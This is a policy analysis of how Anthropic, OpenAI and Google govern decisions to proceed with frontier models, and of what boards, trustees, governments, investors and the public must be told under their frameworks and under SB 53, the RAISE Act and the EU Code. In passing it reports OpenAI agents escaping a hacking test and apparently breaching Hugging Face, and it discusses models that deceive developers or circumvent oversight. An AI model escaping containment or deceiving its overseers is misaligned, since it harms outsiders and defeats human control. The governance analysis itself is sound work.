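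Bloomberg Government (2025) reported in December that OpenAI would also set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced outside cyber defenders and security practitioners. The council is advisory, so OpenAI does not need its approval to go ahead.

### Google's unnamed decision-makers

Google's rules on release and high-risk internal use require approval from what Google calls "the appropriate governance function". For further training, the framework doesn't specify who judges whether the model's security is adequate.

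The framework also doesn't identify the governance function or require it to be independent of the team that built the model. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the section doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

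Google (2026) says in an update on its responsible AI work that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, complements the launch review forums. The council may include people from outside management, although a board member can also be an executive. Google does not describe the council as having a veto.

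The table compares the rules for going ahead with a model.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Staff who write the Capability and Safeguards Reports | Internal experts who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person they designate | An unnamed "governance function" |
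| Who else can block | Nobody named | Board and trustees, if the comparison with rivals plays a major role | Board, by reversing the decision | Nobody named |
| Written record | Capability and Safeguards Reports | Risk Report | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports, and the group's reasoning | Risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Outside review | Expert input, not necessarily before the decision | Compulsory in some cases, but may follow the decision | Optional | Optional |

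### Should executives decide?

Executives can act quickly. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra the day after it concluded that the model might be Critical, and a board that had to schedule a meeting first would probably have been slower. Executives also know more about the model, because they can question the engineers who tested it and see details that the company keeps from outsiders. A director may have only a few hours to read a long technical report.

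But the need for speed is mainly a reason to let executives stop work without waiting for the board. An hour's delay could matter if a model breaks out of its test environment, whereas waiting three days for the board before restarting a training run will rarely do much harm. A framework could let executives pause work immediately but require the board's approval to resume it, though none of the three does.

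The main argument against leaving the decision to executives is that they answer for the cost of a delay, while most of the harm from going ahead too early would fall on other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delay would cost the company $500 million in sales and remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. The delay prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay saves it an expected $100 million, which is less than the sales it would lose. The executives may care about the public and delay anyway, but their financial incentive is to go ahead.

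Board approval doesn't remove this conflict of interest, since directors are also responsible for the company's finances. Anthropic's trustees are further from commercial pressure, which is a good reason to give them a vote in more cases. They would need enough time and technical help to use it well, or they might approve whatever the executives recommended.

There is little public evidence of how these bodies behave when they disagree with management. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but there was no public sign that a board or the trustees had forced either decision, so neither case shows whether a board would stop an executive who wanted to continue.

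Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy is a small example of a company judging its own compliance. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days late. The delay probably made no difference, and Anthropic used the time to improve the tests. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder tests for autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. Anthropic concluded that these lapses, and two others in its testing methods, posed minimal risk. It then rewrote the rules to be more flexible, which included relaxing the deadline it had missed.

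The same rewrite reduced the board's role by removing the requirement that it approve the tests in advance. Anthropic dropped the requirement because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. This is a fair reason not to make directors approve every test, but it doesn't apply to a rare decision to proceed without the required safeguards.

### What staff can do if they object

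Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, employees could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved the decisions they might be complaining about. They could take complaints about the officer's conduct to the board.

Under version 3.4, employees can choose who receives a complaint, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board on all complaints every quarter. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. Since February 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement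 agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

At OpenAI, any employee can raise concerns under a separate company policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate them and correct any confirmed breaches. Staff can also request a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so they may be able to tell when leadership has overruled its advisers. Google's governance section mentions no equivalent channel.

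These channels are designed to catch breaches of the rules, not bad decisions. If Anthropic's two executives follow every step and accept a risk that an engineer considers reckless, the engineer has no breach to report. This is more likely under version 3.4 than version 2.2, because Anthropic now promises less. Neither company promises to suspend a disputed decision while it investigates, so a model could go on sale before anyone has dealt with the complaint.

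Employees also need enough information to object. Until July 2026, Anthropic shared unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic made the change to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew, but fewer people can now check the full evidence behind a decision.

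### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The latest known editions of both companies' frameworks are older than these pledges, so neither gives embedded evaluators a role in approving decisions.

Such evaluators could influence a decision without having a vote. An outside reviewer who receives a finished Risk Report may be commenting on a model already in use, but an evaluator working inside the company could see the tests as they happen and warn the directors before the executives decide. This would help only if the evaluators could speak to the board directly and publish their findings without the kind of veto Anthropic held over METR's sabotage review.

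Anthropic's trustees could give the embedded evaluators a more formal role under the existing policy. The trustees could request an external review and approve the evaluators as the reviewers, provided Anthropic selected them and they met its rules on independence. The evaluators would then have to assess the company's reasoning and could recommend further safeguards, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could still go ahead against their advice.

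## Who has to be told?

None of the three current frameworks requires a company to announce immediately that a model has crossed a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. Most disclosure duties begin when a company releases a model or a regular report falls due. Laws in California, New York and the EU also require reports to regulators, but these too tend to follow a release, a schedule or an accident.

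### The board

The old interim clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came closest to a duty to report the gap. It required executives who wanted to use interim measures to share their plan with the board. Directors would then have known that safeguards were late and what the company meant to use instead. But the policy set no deadline, and it didn't separately require notice if the company skipped interim measures and went straight to withdrawing a model or deleting its weights.

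Version 2.2 also required the Responsible Scaling Officer to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk. Breaches with minimal risk could wait for a quarterly summary. But if Anthropic had handled a gap in safeguards with approved interim measures, it would have been following the policy, so the rule on breaches would not have applied.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the board learns of a gap mainly through the Risk Report, which executives share with it promptly after approving it. Anthropic must also publish analyses of some individual models between reports, but the policy doesn't separately require sending these to the directors, who might not see them until they are published. Anthropic must still tell the board promptly about serious breaches, but a missing safeguard is less likely to count as a breach now that the company promises fewer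 safeguards.

OpenAI's Safeguards Reports should reveal a gap in safeguards, because they cover planned safeguards and any notable limitations in the evidence. If a classifier for hacking requests were unfinished, a competent report would list it as planned and rate the remaining risk higher. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, not the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but directors won't know to ask about a gap they haven't been told about. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the committee may oversee decisions on whether safeguards are sufficient, but didn't specify when anyone must inform it.

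Google's governance section mentions procedures for escalating concerns but not a duty to tell the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Anthropic's trustees

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy entitled the Long-Term Benefit Trust to the same interim plan as the board, but not to the notices about breaches. Under version 3.4, the trustees receive each Risk Report when the directors do. Anthropic must also brief them "regularly", a formal requirement since April 2026 that could mean weekly or quarterly. They would most likely learn from a briefing about any gap in safeguards that opens between reports.

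The trustees presumably see the reports without the public redactions, since they can't otherwise judge whether the public version leaves out too much. Under the policy, they can request an external review, but only of a Risk Report or parts of one. If Anthropic discovered a gap a week after publishing a report, the trustees could request a review of the old report or wait up to six months for one that covers the gap.

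OpenAI's and Google's frameworks give no comparable role to a body outside the company's management and board.

### Governments

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, its basic set of safeguards. This applied whether or not the safeguards for the next level, ASL-3, were ready. Anthropic could have complied by reporting that a model needed ASL-3, without mentioning that half of those safeguards were missing. The policy didn't name the government body, set a deadline or specify what the notice had to contain.

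According to a footnote, if Anthropic continued training a model or deployed it in a limited way instead of launching it publicly, the company would "likely" share details of its evaluations with the government rather than publish them. This was sensible for an interim period, because officials could have learned about a dangerous model without the public, including potential thieves, finding out.

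Version 3.4 contains neither the notice nor the footnote. For the threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to share policy recommendations with policymakers on the most worrying threats. These might help a government prepare for an attack, but officials wouldn't learn from them which model has crossed the threshold or whether its safeguards work.

OpenAI's framework also doesn't require the company to notify a government. It mentions officials as a source of advice, for example on nuclear risks, where much of the relevant information is classified. OpenAI's plan to let government agencies test Astra before deployment went beyond what the framework required.

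Of the three companies, only Google has a current framework that links notifying governments to missing safeguards. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, Google "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities. This condition fits the period between crossing a threshold and having safeguards ready fairly well. But Google decides whether the risk is material, sets no deadline, and could fail to share the information without breaking a promise, because it states only an aim. It could also conclude that a model kept inside the company poses no material risk to the public, so the condition would not apply.

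### The public

Under version 2.2, Anthropic published summaries of its Capability and Safeguards Reports when it deployed a model, but it did not have to publish a plan for interim measures. It promised to release information periodically about possible breaches and other problems in carrying out the policy. It expected to post updates at least every six to twelve months, so outsiders might not have learned of a gap until long after it closed.

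Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires more, including a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must discuss both the thresholds Anthropic has crossed and the industry recommendations it meets, so a candid one would reveal a gap between the two. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model. It must also publish one when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

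Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 30 April. On 1 May, it determines that a new internal model makes sabotage much more likely, and it needs until 1 September to build the safeguards. It must publish an analysis within 30 days, by 31 May, which is three months before the safeguards are ready. But if the classifiers on an existing public model fail on 1 May and are repaired by 1 September, the 30-day deadline doesn't apply. The public might first read about the failure in the next Risk Report, due by 30 October, two months after the repair. That report would have to cover noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, from the safeguards Anthropic had described.

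The gap is larger for weapons. Risk Reports and the 30-day rule cover internal models only if those models pose greater risks of sabotage or automated research. If an internal model could design new biological weapons but added nothing to those two risks, Anthropic would not have to publish anything about it before release. The company may think biological misuse mostly requires outside customers, but its own recommendations for the industry list stolen weights and malicious employees among the dangers.

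OpenAI publishes its findings for "major deployments", including the tests it ran, its reasons for deploying and, for models above High, its safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post that introduced version 2 of the framework, promises these findings "with each frontier model release". The post's promise covers only releases, but the framework also counts some internal uses as deployments, so it could be read strictly as requiring publication for major internal deployments too.

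OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical and confirmed the rating on 1 September. If only external releases count, the framework did not require OpenAI to publish anything until the rollout on 3 September, so the early warning was probably voluntary. On that reading, OpenAI also didn't have to publish a rating for the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and it never did.

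The rules could also change without notice. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI has been rewriting the Preparedness Framework since August. Version 2 of the framework sets no deadline for publishing amendments. Anthropic must publish a new edition of its policy by the day it takes effect.

Google's only passage on disclosing an unmitigated danger is about telling governments. In practice, Google has published its findings around or after a launch. It published those on Gemini 4 Argon after the first people outside the company had access to the model.

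| Who is told | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Any plan for interim measures | Risk Report, promptly after approval | Committee can demand reports | Not mentioned |
| Trustees | Any plan for interim measures | Risk Report and regular briefings | No such body | No such body |
| Governments | Notice that a model needs more than ASL-2 | No duty | No duty | An aim to share information about an unmitigated, material risk |
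| Public | Summaries at deployment | Regular Risk Reports, with extra analyses of some models | Findings at major deployments | No rule for missing mitigations |

### Redactions

All three companies have good reasons to withhold some details. If a company announced that its classifier missed a particular kind of question about nerve agents, it would be showing attackers how to get past it. But it could safely publish that a required safeguard was unfinished and when it expected to finish it.

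Anthropic may redact for legal reasons, to protect its intellectual property, for public safety and for privacy, among other reasons. Since July 2026, it has had to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. Outsiders who review a report must comment on whether the redactions are justified and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement. OpenAI may redact or summarise its findings "where necessary" and doesn't promise to mark what it removed, so readers might not know that it had left out mention of a gap.

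Under its arrangement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders could not check most of the reasoning, but because the redactions were marked, they knew what kind was missing. McCandlish, who defended the redactions, said Anthropic was still weighing their pros and cons, according to ETV Bharat.

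A similar rule would work for interim periods. The company would have to disclose publicly that safeguards were missing, and an outside reviewer would see the details and report whether the company had redacted anything that would change readers' overall assessment.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company. Readers can learn the company's rules from the framework, but not whether a particular model currently meets them.

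A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model. Using the model internally or giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company that withholds a dangerous model doesn't have to publish this summary.

The provision most likely to reveal a missing safeguard requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. If a company assessed an internal model and found its monitoring inadequate, an honest summary should mention it. But the provision doesn't separately require developers to report a missing safeguard. Officials keep the summaries confidential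 and may receive them after the problem has been fixed.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Crossing a threshold without safeguards does not count as an incident, because the definition mostly requires actual harm, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

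It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach met that last definition. The agents escaped during a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed the test to see whether they would attack outsiders. If the breach qualified, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after finding that its agents were probably responsible. A developer whose models all behaved well during the interim period would have no such duty, however dangerous the models were.

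Finally, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the published framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company can therefore stay silent about an unfinished classifier, unless another duty requires it to speak, but it could break the law by telling customers that all its safeguards are working. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

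### New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely resembles California's law. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The shorter deadline helps after an accident, but a missing safeguard is not by itself a reportable incident. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. It would have been more useful than any of the reports in the period before safeguards are ready.

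Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining that judgement, normally by the time they put the model on the European market. They must also report serious incidents, with deadlines from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

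The duty to update the Model Report comes closest to a duty to disclose a gap. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities and new uses within OpenAI's own systems that materially increase the risk. Suppose OpenAI is selling a model in Europe when further training makes it much better at hacking, and the existing safeguards are no longer enough. OpenAI would have to reassess the risk and revise its report to the AI Office, even if nobody had yet misused the model.

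This duty has two weaknesses for the interim period. OpenAI updates the report "as appropriate" after it completes the new assessment, so officials might not hear of the gap for weeks. A model that has never reached the European market usually has no Model Report to update, and OpenAI says its document covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. The public may see less than the AI Office does, since the Code calls for only summaries, and only where they are needed to manage the risks.

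| Law or code | What a company must disclose | Must it disclose a gap as such? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Its framework, risk summaries at release, assessments of internal use, and incidents | No, though an assessment of internal use may reveal one to state officials |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Its framework and safety incidents, within 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A Model Report, updates to it, and serious incidents | Partly, if the gap undermines the case for a model already on the market |

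### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on the most severe dangers, such as threats to humanity's existence, while separate compliance frameworks deal with these laws and their definitions. California's SB 53 sets a much lower bar for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It covers cyber attacks, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold.

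California's SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, the state can't necessarily penalise the company for missing the 30-day deadline in its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. A misleading Risk Report could still break the law, because the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to any document.

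SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and how it reviews safeguards before extensive internal use. The company must then follow that description. A framework with nothing on the subject would be unlawful, so the objection that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment is hard to reconcile with the law. A much stronger objection is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for those safeguards. A company can comply by describing a review and carrying it out, without promising to stop using the model if the review goes badly.

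OpenAI's equivalent document repeats the definition of a Critical cyber model almost word for word as its highest risk tier, but leaves out the instruction to halt development. It states that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. For internal use, it says only that a model "may be approved" if the risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI should not approve internal use otherwise, but a violation would be easier to prosecute if the document said so explicitly.

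### Investors

Securities law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares, and its test for disclosure is whether a fact is material. In the United States, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

This test can give a different answer from a safety framework. If Anthropic used a model with weak safeguards internally for two weeks, the danger to the public might be serious, but investors might not need to know if the effect on profits was negligible. Delaying the next model's training by six weeks makes the public safer, but investors might well need to know because it could cost the company a lot of revenue.

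Zinner describes how Anthropic used its prospectus to tell investors about its AI research threshold. In one amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the next, on 10 November, it announced that it had. Describing an event as possible after it has happened can mislead investors, which may explain the update. In a system card a day earlier, Anthropic had assessed only Claude Mythos 5.2, and called that assessment "uncertain". Investors care more about the company's future than about one model, so the broader statement belonged in the prospectus.

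Investors also have stronger remedies than the public. People who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. Under SB 53, the public has to rely on the attorney general to enforce the law, and a company can defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith. A voluntary safety framework generally gives outsiders no right to sue.

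But securities law doesn't require a company to describe its safeguards in detail. A prospectus wouldn't have to mention a missing classifier, for example, if its absence made little difference to the business. Once the company's shares are listed, federal law also doesn't require it to publish every material fact immediately, and many disclosures can wait for a quarterly or annual report.

In this case, investors still heard first. The 30-day deadline in the Responsible Scaling Policy applies to a model already in internal use. Anthropic's determination was based on future models, so it did not clearly start that deadline. The policy's next fixed deadline for Anthropic to explain its position was February 2027, when a Risk Report was due six months after the August one. McCandlish had promised an earlier analysis, but the policy did not require it.
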